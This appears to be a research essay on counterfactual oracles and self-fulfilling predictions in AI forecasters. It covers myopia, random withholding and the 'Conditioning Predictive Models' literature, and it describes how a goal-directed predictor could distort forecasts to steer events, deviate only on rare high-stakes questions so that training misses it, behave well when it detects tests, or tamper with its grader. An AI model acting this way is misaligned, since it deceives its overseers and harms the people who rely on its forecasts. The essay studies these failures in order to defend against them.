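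A counterfactual predictor may be unsafe even though it describes a world it cannot affect, because it may choose its forecast for the effects that forecast will have on the real world. Hudson and Treutlein therefore call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its forecast when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it takes those effects into account. They compare a consequence-aware counterfactual predictor to a person asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends.

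Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt this year if nobody sees a forecast. Three predictors all estimate this correctly. Each also predicts that the operators will probably publish its answer, and that an answer of 60 percent would scare off the company's lenders. A consequence-blind predictor does not use the information about the lenders and answers 10 percent. A consequence-aware predictor whose only goal is accuracy about the world where nobody sees the forecast also answers 10 percent, because the lenders' reaction does not affect that world. A consequence-aware predictor whose goal is for the company to fail answers 60 percent. On historical questions, where the company has already failed or survived, all three give the same answer because a false answer could not change the outcome.

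Hudson and Treutlein conclude that a counterfactual predictor is safer than a factual one only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

Conversely, a factual predictor could be consequence-blind if it had an accurate model of the computer it runs on but didn't recognize that computer as its own. To forecast the share price, it would have to forecast the computer's output, which depends on the computer's forecast of its own output, and so on. It might announce a fixed point without having chosen it for any purpose. Hudson and Treutlein think this could be safer than deliberate choice, but they worry that nobody knows which fixed point would result. Heitzig regards any freedom to pick among fixed points as a plausible way for hidden goals to emerge, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

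A predictor could also ignore its influence either because it does not know it has any, or because it knows but has an objective to which that influence is irrelevant. Ignorance would be safer, but it is hard to arrange. Developers would need to find and remove the model's knowledge of its own existence, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model could never work this out. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough of a clue. One commenter on the post also objected that impairing an AI's understanding is unnatural and that such a design is likely to break. Training on withheld forecasts is much easier, but it leaves the predictor's knowledge of its influence intact, so safety depends on the predictor never using that knowledge.

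### Goals that extend beyond the current question

Hudson and Treutlein describe two non-myopic goals that sound almost the same: maximising total accuracy over all the forecasts the predictor will ever make, and minimising total inaccuracy. If accuracy is one minus the Brier score, an easy question with an expected Brier score of 0.1 adds 0.9 to total accuracy and 0.1 to total inaccuracy. The first goal therefore favours an endless stream of easy questions, while the second favours an end to questions. On a fixed set of training questions, a predictor with either goal can't change the number or difficulty of the questions, so it forecasts just like a myopic predictor.

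Describing a counterfactual world doesn't help either, because a counterfactual predictor with one of these goals would still gain by distorting its answers if that led people to ask it the questions it prefers.

One reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* found the discussion strange because oracles seemed obviously myopic by default. An author agreed that myopia was more likely than not, but said that no gradient pushed towards it and that there was no way to guarantee it or test for it. Another commenter was working on a test for one particular definition of myopia.

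Predictors might also differ in how they treat forecasts they have already made. Suppose a predictor forecasts in March that a merger will probably go through, and in May somebody asks it a related question. If its goal is for its forecasts to turn out right, it could use the May answer to make the merger more likely. If its goal was only to get the best expected score when it made the March forecast, it has no reason in May to make that forecast come true. Both goals fit historical data equally well, because those data contain no opportunities to influence the outcome of an earlier forecast.

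A predictor might simply report its estimated probabilities rather than try to get a good score. In training, both goals lead to the same behaviour, because a proper scoring rule gives honest reports the best expected score. They can lead to different behaviour when predictions affect outcomes and there are several fixed points, meaning predictions that would be accurate if announced. If 80 percent and 30 percent are both fixed points, their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.21 (lower is better), so a predictor trying to get the best score announces 80 percent. A predictor that only reports its estimates has no reason to favour either, so something else must determine which one it announces. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect plain reporting, because it is simpler.

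Predictors that use different decision theories can also fit the same labels. A causal reasoner considers only what its forecast causes, while an acausal reasoner also considers what its choice implies about the choices of similar systems, including itself at other times. A predictor that ignores both kinds of influence is consequence-blind.

Acausal reasoning can cancel the benefits of myopia. Suppose that shading a forecast by 5 percentage points calms the market, which worsens today's expected score by 0.0025 and improves tomorrow's by 0.01. A myopic predictor that reasons causally won't shade, because only tomorrow's question benefits. A myopic predictor that reasons acausally might note that yesterday's predictor was the same system facing the same choice. If it shades today, it very probably shaded yesterday too, which would have made today's question easier. It therefore expects today's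 score to be 0.0075 better if it shades, so it does, even though it doesn't care about tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, in which a model plays against its own previous move, has the same structure. On historical questions, shading doesn't affect any outcome, so an acausal reasoner behaves just like a causal one.

These arguments are about what the data allow, not what training is likely to produce. Hudson and Treutlein themselves expect myopia and hope for causal reasoning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the randomness of training and an inner optimiser that generalises badly as separate worries, since either might produce a dangerous predictor. How likely a dangerous predictor is depends on what kinds of system training tends to produce.

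Different goals can also fit the same training data in other AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that fitness-seekers, schemers and what it calls "kludges" would all behave the same in training. A kludge pursues a collection of narrower aims that happened to correlate with success in training. In a forecasting system, it might start from the historical base rate and then move towards the market price. Such a kludge would probably be harmless, but its training record would look the same as a schemer's.

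Past behaviour may still provide some information. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers a medical AI that has developed its own concept of how a patient's disease is progressing. This concept correlates with the measure the AI's developers use but differs from it. One can in principle use a good training record to work out limits on what the AI will do in new situations, but only with some assumption about how closely the concept and the measure are related.

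### Three ways to make the loss small

Even stating what goal a safe predictor should have is surprisingly hard. Commenters on Wei Dai's post about counterfactual oracles discussed several candidates.

Alex Turner opened the discussion by objecting that the scoring program runs on a physical machine in the oracle's own world. He added that making the program hard to hack runs into the same problem as keeping an AI in a box, because the operators are "still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai asked whether simple precautions would at least make the danger much smaller, such as holding the output in a memory buffer until a basic program compared it with an independently produced label.

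Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent won't optimise for hacking the grader. The gradient of (p − y)² gives the direction that moves the forecast p towards the label y, and it contains no term for breaking into the program that computes the loss. An oracle that hacked its grader to get zero loss would stop receiving updates, but so would one that copied itself to another computer. Christiano thought both possibilities belonged to the study of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system's own goal to match the objective it was trained on.

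Wei Dai agreed and tried to specify the inner goal that the operators want. The first attempt was a system that minimises the actual distance between its output and the label, rather than the number the grading program computes. Such a system has no reason to hack the program. But Wei Dai then noticed that it could also reduce the distance by changing the label, for example by moving a share price it was asked to forecast. The operators really want a system that minimises the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does.

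| What the system tries to minimise | What it would do if it got the chance |
|---|---|
| The loss that the grading program computes | Tamper with the program |
| The actual distance between forecast and label | Change the label to match the forecast |
| The same distance, treating the label as beyond its influence | Go on forecasting |

As long as they have no chance to tamper during training, all three systems give the same forecasts. The last, the one Wei Dai found unnatural, is consequence-blind with respect to the label.

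Treating the label as fixed seems unnatural mainly if one already thinks of the predictor as an agent pursuing a goal, because such an agent would have to overlook an obvious way to achieve that goal. A system that computes a probability from a question, without considering what its output might achieve, can treat the label as fixed without ignoring anything. Wei Dai's argument is therefore much more worrying for predictors that search over possible outputs than for those that don't.

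### When a predictor cares about later questions anyway

In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later mentored Hudson and Treutlein on their post, distinguished two ways a predictor could become non-myopic, meaning that it cares about later questions. If this happens under population-based training, which explicitly rewards performance across episodes, the fault lies in the outer objective. If it happens under ordinary training, it is an inner failure. Hubinger found the second case quite plausible, because non-myopic systems might be simpler or easier for training to find.

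Wei Dai doubted that a far-sighted predictor would stay far-sighted under gradient descent. Such a predictor presumably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks. Turning them down would improve its score on the current question, so gradient descent should keep turning them down until the predictor is fully myopic.

Hubinger disagreed, with reinforcement learning in mind. Agents trained that way learn to discount later rewards within an episode, but training doesn't set a discount rate for rewards after the episode ends. If an agent's actions in one episode can affect the next, Hubinger thought it most natural for the agent to continue discounting past the artificial boundary between them. Wei Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained by supervised learning need not have several steps within an episode, so it would have no learned discounting to extend.

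Wei Dai's answer is convincing for a predictor that reads a question and immediately outputs a number. It's less convincing for current forecasting systems, which take many steps to search for information and reason before they answer, and so are more like Hubinger's agents.

This training also works only if looking ahead changes the forecasts that are scored. If a far-sighted predictor skews every forecast by 5 points, every training question produces a gradient that reduces its far-sightedness. But if it skews forecasts only when the stakes are exceptional, ordinary questions produce no such gradient, because its forecasts on them are unaffected.

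### What random withholding rules out

Different goals are hardest to tell apart when the training data is historical, because training never includes a question on which they disagree. Random withholding changes this because, as *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues, the predictor can't tell the live questions it trains on from the ones people rely on.

Several of the policies that fit historical data perfectly do badly under this scheme. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment with fictional companies, the company that would earn 6 without a published forecast has a fixed point of 10.5. A factual predictor that accounts for its readers' reactions would forecast 10.5, and would be wrong by 4.5 whenever the operators withheld the forecast. A predictor that forecasts 60 percent instead of 10 percent to bring about a bankruptcy worsens its expected Brier score by 0.25 on every withheld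 question of that kind.

Training also penalizes acausal shading, whatever the reasoning behind it. Yesterday's forecasts may have moved the market, but today's forecast goes unread, so the probability of the outcome is already fixed. A forecast 5 points away from that probability scores 0.0025 worse on average than an honest one. A predictor that uses a question in May to make its March forecast come true has to distort its May forecast, which the operators may also withhold and score.

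Random withholding is therefore a strong answer to the underspecification argument against constant steering, but the goal of steering may remain. A predictor might stop exaggerating bankruptcy risks because training removed that goal, or because it learned to exaggerate only when doing so would most advance the goal.

The operators could undo some of this protection. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people want answers to all their questions, so if the draw hides one answer, they are likely to ask again in different words. If the second answer is released and affects the outcome, that outcome becomes the label for the first answer. When the predictor forecasts p both times, the event's probability is f(p), just as if the operators had published the first answer, so training again pushes towards a fixed point. The operators could prevent this by withholding every answer on a topic for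 as long as one question about it is in training, but then they would have to do without any forecast on that topic.

### Rare deviations

Suppose a predictor is honest on 9,999 questions out of 10,000. On the remaining one, the unread probability is 10 percent and it says 90, because that forecast would set off something it wants. The deviation is 0.8, so the expected penalty on that question is 0.8² = 0.64. Averaged over all 10,000 questions, it is

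0.64 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000064.

A predictor that was wrong by 0.8 percentage points on every question would have the same excess score. If the operators withhold 1 percent of forecasts, the training data includes one of these deviations for every million forecasts.

| Size of deviation | How often | Added to the average Brier score | Training cases per million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Every forecast | 0.01 | 10,000 |
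| 0.8 | 1 in 100 | 0.0064 | 100 |
| 0.01 | Every forecast | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000064 | 1 |

A service that makes a thousand forecasts a day would take almost three years to make a million. Over that time the predictor would deviate about 100 times, and people would read about 99 of the distorted forecasts. There is about an even chance that none of the first 68 or 69 would enter training. If one distorted forecast is enough for the predictor's goal, there is a 99 percent chance that the operators release that forecast.

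The one case that does enter training may not attract much attention either. The event will probably not happen, which would give the 90 percent forecast a poor Brier score of 0.81. But honest forecasts of 90 percent also fail one time in ten. If a thousand of the 10,000 withheld forecasts are near 90 percent, about a hundred of them will fail anyway, and nobody will have a reason to single out one more. The training procedure does respond to this failure, but only with one update among 10,000.

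Random withholding allows this because it hides which forecasts will be withheld but not which questions are important. The deviating predictor can pick a question where influence is highly valuable to it and accept a 1 percent chance that nobody will read the answer, without having to guess the outcome of the draw.

Christiano states this limitation explicitly in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only average behaviour over long periods matters. In such a situation, continued training is enough to handle changes in the system's inputs if the objective is good. The system may do badly for a while, but retraining will correct it before it does much harm.

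Christiano's formal target is that over T decisions the system should lose no more than about

ρ · k · √T

compared with an aligned system, up to a constant factor. Here ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training catches up. If k is 1 and T is 10,000, the permitted loss is about 100 times the worst that one decision can do. For a forecast that can cost one trader $1,000 at most, that comes to $100,000, or $10 per forecast, which may well be acceptable. For a forecast that can start a bank run, it permits a hundred bank runs.

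A forecasting service would also have a long delay. If questions take three months to resolve and the service answers a thousand a day, it makes about 90,000 more forecasts before the first result comes in. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple learning problems with convex losses. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but the argument for that is heuristic.

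Instead of sampling uniformly, operators could withhold half of the forecasts on the highest-stakes questions. Each deviation there would then have an even chance of ending up in training instead of causing harm, but people would lose half of the forecasts they most wanted. Operators could also put every question to a second predictor and hold back any answer on which the two differ widely. This catches a forecast of 90 that should be 10 before anyone reads it, and it needs no label. It fails if the second predictor has the same flaw, and it will produce many false alarms when one predictor has more information than the other.

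Another option is adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it until those inputs no longer do so. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists several ways this can fail. Users may come across dangerous inputs that the testers never considered, or search for them with greater resources, and an intelligent system may behave well on purpose when it detects signs that it is in training. The search also becomes impractical when the bad behaviour is extremely rare. Random withholding removes the signs of training from questions that people really ask, but questions that testers invent to elicit bad behaviour may still look artificial.

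### Deviations too small to notice

A predictor could also steer outcomes by distorting its forecasts slightly all the time. A distortion of one percentage point would usually achieve very little. But in the hospital example from Hudson's work on scoring rules, patients get extra care only if their predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For a patient whose risk is 70.5 percent, a forecast of 69.5 percent would prevent the extra care and add only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

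A difference of that size is hard to tell from chance. On questions with a 70 percent chance, an honest forecaster's Brier score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so an average excess of 0.0001 would take about 13 million withheld forecasts to reach two standard errors. If the predictor shaded every forecast downwards, the operators would need only about 8,400 forecasts to detect it by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. But a predictor with a goal probably wouldn't shade everything in the same direction. It might lower the risk for some patients and raise it for others, so that the average came out right. To detect this, the operators would have to guess which patients' forecasts were shaded in the same direction.

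Training might correct this shading better than the operators can, because the updates act directly on whatever part of the model determines which way it shades, without anyone having to name the groups. With enough withheld questions, a steady bias of one point should shrink. Small constant distortions are therefore a less serious problem than large rare ones, which almost never produce an update.

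### Questions that never get a label

Operators can't get the answers to some questions in time for training. Nobody will find out whether a bankrupt company would have survived with a loan that the bank refused. A forecast about 2090 will get its label far too late for today's predictor. Operators can include such questions in the random draw, but doing so makes no difference, because a withheld forecast can't be scored without a label.

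A predictor can recognise many unlabelled questions from their wording, so the problem with historical data applies fully here. Policies that agree on every labelled question can still differ in any way on the unlabelled ones. People especially want advice on unlabelled questions, because these include most comparisons between a plan they will follow and one they won't. Human judges could supply the missing labels by reading and rating the predictor's answers, but the labels would then depend on how persuasive the predictor was.

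The same applies to any explanation that comes with a forecast. A whole-number percentage has only 101 possible values, so it leaves little room for manipulation, while a page of text leaves a great deal. If developers don't score the text, training on withheld forecasts does not directly shape its content. If they reward explanations that readers like, they train the predictor to affect its readers. They can avoid this by releasing only the number, but "60 percent" with no reasons is hard to check and often hard to use.

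### After training stops

Operators can't use the forecasts they withhold, so they may eventually decide that the predictor is good enough, freeze its parameters and release every forecast. After that, a distorted forecast can no longer lead to a correction. If the predictor was honest only because any answer might be used in training, it loses that reason once it can tell that training is over, perhaps from a news article about its own release.

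Even a predictor that can't tell may go wrong, because the world changes and its old training covers less and less of what people ask. The operators could keep withholding a small share of forecasts indefinitely, as the original proposal for online learning requires. Even without further training, they could use the withheld forecasts to check whether accuracy is slipping.

Permanent training would not deter a predictor that could achieve its goal with a single forecast. For example, if investors read a forecast and sell their shares, causing a crash, a later update can change the predictor's future forecasts but cannot undo the crash.

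## What the literature on conditioning predictive models says about counterfactual oracles

When operators withhold a forecast, whoever wanted it doesn't get it, and the operators have to wait for the outcome before they can train on it. It would be much easier to ask a finished model what would happen if nobody read its answer. The researchers who examined this shortcut most closely, for large language models, ended up fairly pessimistic about it. Some of their objections also apply to training on forecasts that actually went unread, but the most obvious one doesn't.

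### Choosing what the model should assume

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what its "cameras" would show. A camera is whatever turns events in the world into training data. For a language model, the camera is the whole process from people writing on the internet to a developer's software collecting and filtering their text. To predict that text well, the model needs some representation of the world that produced it.

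To prompt such a model, a user gives it an observation and asks what else the cameras would show in a world where that observation appeared. The model infers the most likely causes, which the user doesn't get to choose, and predicts a continuation from them. Suppose the observation is that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model that has the information that he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake.

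A user also can't condition a predictive model directly on a fact about the world, such as "nobody read this forecast." At most, the user can supply a document from which the model might infer that fact.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use this method to obtain AI safety research by having a model predict what human researchers would write in favourable circumstances. In a small trial, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. The text contained no such solution, but the label had changed what kind of document the model was predicting.

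All of this assumes that the model is a predictor and not an agent posing as one, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss separately. Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem even if that assumption holds.

### Where the training data run out

A model trained on historical text has never influenced its own training data, so training rewarded it neither for taking its influence into account nor for ignoring it. Once people read its forecasts, what it does depends on how it generalises. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, describes the same problem for oracles in general.

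Language models have an extra reason to consider how their own predictions affect outcomes. Their training text contains many examples of people working out how a forecast will change what happens, and it probably includes forecasts by earlier models too. A model that has learned to predict such text has also learned that reasoning.

The model might follow the loop for a few steps and then stop. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, a fictional company earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60 percent of the forecast if somebody does. A model that ignores its readers predicts 6. If it allows for their reaction to that number, it predicts 7.8, and further rounds give 8.88 and then 9.53, approaching the fixed point of 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows where a model would start or how many rounds it would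 go.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives more weight to the risk that a model might choose its forecast for the effect it will have. Even a myopic predictor, optimizing only the accuracy of today's forecast, has an incentive to look for a forecast that makes the outcome nearly certain. Highly predictable worlds aren't generally good ones. For example, the paper notes that living people are harder to predict than dead people.

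Refusing to go along with a forecast that leads somewhere terrible can protect people only if they can tell where it leads. Such refusals give the model an incentive to find futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast, and people are not good judges of complicated futures. Sometimes they can't stop a bad outcome even when they see it clearly. For example, anyone who hears that share prices will fall is better off selling, even though all the shareholders would prefer that nobody sold.

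### A random number that tells people to look away

The direct remedy is to ask the model about a world in which nobody reads its forecast. But people who own a powerful predictor rarely ignore it, so the model has to infer why nobody read this forecast. One possible explanation is that a deceptive AI has already taken over. If the model infers this, it will predict whatever that AI would want the cameras to show.

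Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest giving the model a more innocent explanation for why its output is ignored. Users commit in advance to let a true random number generator, such as a quantum one, decide whether they look at the output. They should have really made this commitment, or at least be willing to make it, so that the model doesn't treat it as odd. They then ask the model what happens if the draw comes out as "ignore the output". A deceptive AI can't influence a truly random number, so the draw should give the model no evidence about whether such an AI exists.

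Unfortunately, "truly random" is another fact that users cannot put into a prompt. The model sees only a report that the number came up, and a hidden AI could have hacked the generator or faked the report. Let s be the probability the model gives, before reading the prompt, to a hidden AI that would fake this observation. Let r be the probability that the observation would arise honestly if there were no such AI. After reading the prompt, the model should believe in the hidden AI with probability

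s / (s + (1 − s)r).

When r falls below s, the hidden AI becomes the more likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a limit on how improbable a condition can safely be.

A single coin toss hardly matters here. The difficulty grows when the question covers a longer period, during which people have to ignore one forecast after another. Suppose that s is one in a thousand and each forecast gets its own toss.

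| Forecasts ignored in a row | Chance of this happening honestly | Probability of a hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 51% |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 99.9% |

One toss could decide for a whole year whether people read the predictor's output, which would keep r close to a half. But this works only if the model's predictions assume that people kept their promise and left a useful predictor unread for a year. These figures are also somewhat pessimistic. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully true that the hidden AI knows exactly which observation to fake, as the figures assume, and that the real risk to users is therefore lower.

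A long run of convenient random numbers also looks like evidence of a simulation. People in the predicted world might notice it, conclude that somebody is simulating them and behave differently. The model might infer that its training data come from a simulation whose operators can change the world whenever they like, and it could then predict almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues call this "anthropic capture" and doubt that any prompt can fix it, since whatever the prompt describes could also happen in a simulation.

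Hubinger and colleagues consider it a more serious problem with the random-number commitment than the suspicious people in the predicted world that an ignored forecast can still affect events if another model infers it. Suppose an investment bank ignores its own predictor, but a rival's model works out what that predictor would have forecast, and investors trade on the result. The bank's predictor then once again has to find a forecast that will be accurate given how investors respond to it. Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to make a model ignore all such situations, and are "generally pessimistic" about conditioning on people ignoring the output.

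### Predicting the past, or ignoring consequences

Users could ask only about past events, which a forecast can't change. This works only if the model correctly places those events in its past. If it mistakenly treats them as still unfolding, it may still try to influence them. Asking about a hypothetical world has an advantage over this approach, because the model only has to predict what would happen in that world and doesn't have to treat it as real.

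In the cautious version, users ask only about the time between the newest training data and the creation of the model. Data on how things turned out can't bias the model's predictions, but the period is short and would yield little useful research. In the more ambitious version, users ask about a past that went differently. For example, they might tell a model with data up to 2022 that a nuclear war broke out in 2020, and ask what researchers wrote afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues find this very promising if the model generalises well, since it could then predict decades of a world without advanced AI. However, the model's training data shows that there was no such war, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or as the work of a deceptive AI.

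Even the cautious version leaves the model with one fact about the future, which is that somebody built it. The model might skew every history it predicts towards its own creation, so that the predictor reappears in a world that was supposed to exclude it. The resulting forecasts might be self-fulfilling only in that imagined world, which Hubinger and colleagues think could be an acceptable failure. It would still be dangerous if the same forecasts were also self-fulfilling in the real world.

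Similar models pose another problem. A predictor may be absent from the world it describes while models trained in much the same way are present, and it can predict that their forecasts will match its own. If their forecast of a crash would cause one, then a crash is also a good forecast for this predictor, even though its own forecast has no effect.

A consequence-blind predictor would avoid all of this because it never takes the effects of its forecast into account. Hubinger and colleagues agree that consequence-blindness would be ideal, but find the concept hard to define. A forecast can influence events through the people who read it and through AI systems that anticipate it, and it can change which questions people ask next, or how many. It is unclear whether ordinary training would favour a predictor that ignores all of these effects.

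"Conditioning Predictive Models" briefly considers aiming for a model with a particular decision theory instead. A model that reasons causally would ignore its correlation with similar models. A model using "lonely" causal decision theory would also treat its choice as having no effect on any other agent. But nobody knows how to control which decision theory a model learns, and the paper questions whether a predictor has one at all.

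Developers could at least look for signs of the problem. An appendix to the paper proposes telling a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model steering towards predictability should favour simple experiments. The developers then repeat the question, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer, and see whether the bias disappears. This is a good test for a model that isn't trying to hide anything, but Hubinger and colleagues admit that a deceptive model could act as if it had no such bias.

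### Worlds without powerful AI

With the bank's rival and the similar models, the forecast reaches the world through another AI system, so it isn't enough for the model to describe a world where people ignore its own output. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI at all.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives a separate reason to want something like a counterfactual oracle. If a prompt describes work that is too good for a human, the model may predict that an AI produced it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by a human, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The model could likewise attribute a brilliant research paper to an AI, and that AI might be malign. It would be enough for the imagined AIs to be harmless to avoid this danger, but self-fulfilling predictions require a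 stricter condition, because even a harmless predictor's forecast can affect the outcome it predicts.

The paper's suggestions for describing such a world to a model include a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips, a catastrophic solar flare, and a nuclear war that some AI safety researchers survive. These events need to slow AI down a great deal without being too improbable, but they don't need to be desirable.

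This strategy seems open to the same objection as the random-number commitment. Removing every powerful AI from the world is a much bigger change than having people ignore one forecast, and the floor on improbable conditions still applies. That floor also depends on the model's probabilities, not the users'. If the model predicts international politics better than they do and assigns nuclear war a very low probability, the prompt could fall below the floor without anyone noticing. The strategy looked more feasible in early 2023 than it does now, because recent training data describe a world in which powerful AI already exists. Training only on older data would move the starting point back, but would also lose much of what makes a current model useful.

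A little over a year after the proposal, Hudson, one of its authors, wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* that reactions had been mostly positive but that there had been little discussion, and suspected that the paper's length was partly to blame. A sceptical commenter replied that the proposal had not caught on because conditioning beats ordinary training only if users understand exactly which imagined world a prompt leads to, which is very hard to find out. If users just try prompts until the answers look good, they are selecting outputs by their appeal, much as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. The commenter also thought it safer to get the most out of a smaller model than to wait for one powerful enough to do the same work through conditioning alone.

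Hudson largely agreed about the models of the time, but expected developers to build the more powerful ones anyway, and thought that self-fulfilling predictions would then be a problem whatever people used the models for. Hudson seems right to me about what is at stake, since the commenter's criticism counts against conditioning as a plan but doesn't solve the problem that conditioning was meant to solve.

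### Asking about an unread answer, and training on one

The term "counterfactual oracle" refers to two different procedures. In one, users ask a trained model what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the other, operators actually hide some of the model's answers, wait to see what happens, and train the model on those outcomes.

Definitions of a counterfactual oracle often blur what it optimises with how it is trained. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes it as a system that optimises its reward in the world where no one reads its answer, and covers the training procedure in a separate set of diagrams. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) is clearer because its erasures, the cases where no one reads the answer, happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Its operators can therefore read every answer, but they can't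 check the system's predictions about what follows an erasure against a real one.

The random-number commitment and the training procedure both use a random draw to decide whether people see a forecast, but the draw serves different purposes. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, it determines which forecasts the operators score, while in the 2023 proposal it gives the model a harmless reason for its answer going unread, whether or not the answer is scored. Hubinger and colleagues mention the training procedure only in their list of open problems, where they ask how best to train for counterfactual oracles and cite Wei Dai's post.

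The objection about improbable conditions mostly disappears when the forecasts really do go unread. If operators withhold one forecast in a hundred, the predictor doesn't have to assume a hidden AI to explain why nobody read a particular one. The people in those rounds are real and having an ordinary day, with no reason to suspect a simulation. Operators can also inspect the machine that selects which forecasts to withhold and check whether its choices are random, whereas before, the randomness depended on how a model interpreted a prompt.

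It might be possible to combine the two procedures. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling training texts with their true dates and web addresses, so that users can later ask for a text from a particular time and place. They think users may safely supply false labels later, as long as none appear in training. Operators could do the same with withheld forecasts by attaching the label "nobody will read this" to every question, but training only on the questions where the label turned out to be true. When someone does read a forecast, it would then describe what would happen if nobody read it. Training would have repeatedly tested forecasts of that kind against real outcomes. Armstrong's sequence predictor, which uses a special erasure message, works in much the same way.

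The objection about rival predictors does apply to counterfactual oracles. In the earlier example, the company earns 6 without a forecast. Suppose a rival studies the predictor's released forecasts and publishes a guess whenever one is missing. The predictor forecasts 6, the operators hide it, the rival guesses 6, and the company earns 7.8. Training moves the forecast to 7.8, the rival's guess follows, and the company next earns 8.88. The forecast climbs to 10.5, the fixed point that withholding forecasts was supposed to keep out of training, even though no forecast influenced its own label.

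The predictor drifts to a fixed point rather than steering toward a particular one, because it isn't rewarded for reaching one over another. If there are several, which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

Similar models cause a worse problem. Suppose a developer sells one predictor to a hundred firms, and each firm independently withholds a random one in a hundred of its forecasts. An event has a 50 percent chance if nobody hears a forecast, but the public believes whatever most of the firms announce. If every copy says 90 percent, about 99 firms publish that number and the chance rises to 90 percent. The one withheld forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.25 it would have if every copy had said 50 percent, so exaggerating improves the score that was supposed to expose it.

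Gradient descent on a single forecast still doesn't reward this, because it treats the label as fixed. Selection among whole models would reward it, because all the copies change together, and a predictor that reasons about its copies might also work it out. The developer can prevent it by withholding a question from all hundred firms at once, but can't do that for a competitor's model that reasons similarly.

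Actually withholding the oracle's answers doesn't remove the problems posed by simulations or malign AIs either. Wei Dai listed versions of both among the problems that remain for a trained counterfactual oracle. The oracle might conclude that it is in a simulation whose operators will one day alter its training labels. Or it might predict that a hostile AI or government will take control of the labels, and give answers that serve that AI or government.

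The operators might ask for the text of a research report that will appear in three years. If a hostile AI exists by then, it could write the report to manipulate people in the present, and the oracle would pass on the message by predicting it well. Hiding the forecast would not prevent this, because the forecast is accurate. A shorter answer would leave less room for such a message, but Hubinger and colleagues wanted research reports.

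Training on withheld forecasts is least able to teach a model to predict what researchers would discover in a world without AI, because nobody can observe what they would discover. This kind of training suits questions whose outcomes will soon be known, but conditioning is attractive mainly for questions without such outcomes, where nothing can show that the model has understood the question.

Heitzig, who objects to asking about an unread answer, proposes keeping the ordinary question and having the oracle reply with a range. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle has nothing to decide. In the simplest case, the oracle starts with the chance of the event if it declines to answer. It then calculates what the chance would be if people reacted to that number, and repeats the calculation with each new number until the result stops changing. Its answer is the range from the first number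 to the last.

In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, the accurate forecasts were 10, 60 and 90 percent. If the chance of a run is 40 percent when the newspaper prints nothing, Heitzig's rule gives a range of 10 to 40 percent. If that chance is 70 percent, the range is 70 to 90 percent. A depositor might reasonably want a narrower range, but the oracle can't use its choice of fixed point to start a run.

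The starting point is close to what a predictor learns from withheld forecasts, so the two approaches could work together. The remaining steps are harder to learn because the oracle must know how people would react to forecasts it never publishes. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate those reactions when only the published answer ever has an observable outcome.

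## Whether prediction training favours plain predictors or goal-directed ones

A predictor that only reports its beliefs and one that aims for a market crash can get the same scores on labels that neither could affect, so the scores don't determine which of them training produces. But among systems that fit the data equally well, training produces some kinds more easily than others, a tendency machine-learning researchers call inductive bias. If that bias strongly favours plain predictors, operators will probably get one even though the labels don't guarantee it.

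Hubinger and colleagues are fairly hopeful that prediction training favours plain predictors. They think prediction is the easiest goal to get right of all those one might want to give a powerful AI system, mainly because it is simple.

### What a capable predictor might be

Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a language model might be. They discard four as implausible in a very capable model: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of which word follows which, a simulator that imitates one person at a time, and an agent that pursues a stand-in for accuracy, such as good grammar. They distinguish the other five by what each keeps track of (its "camera", in a wider sense than before) and how it turns that into an output.

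| Candidate | What it keeps track of | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain predictor | What a particular physical data source will show | Reports the likeliest observation |
| General inductor | Every possible source of its data, weighted by fit | Combines the predictions for all of them |
| Loss minimiser | What the training set contains, assuming it is in training | Picks the output with the lowest expected loss |
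| Long-run accuracy maximiser | Future questions and their correct answers | May sacrifice today's accuracy for later accuracy |
| Deceptive agent | Whatever it wants, such as a falling share price | Picks the output that gets it the most |

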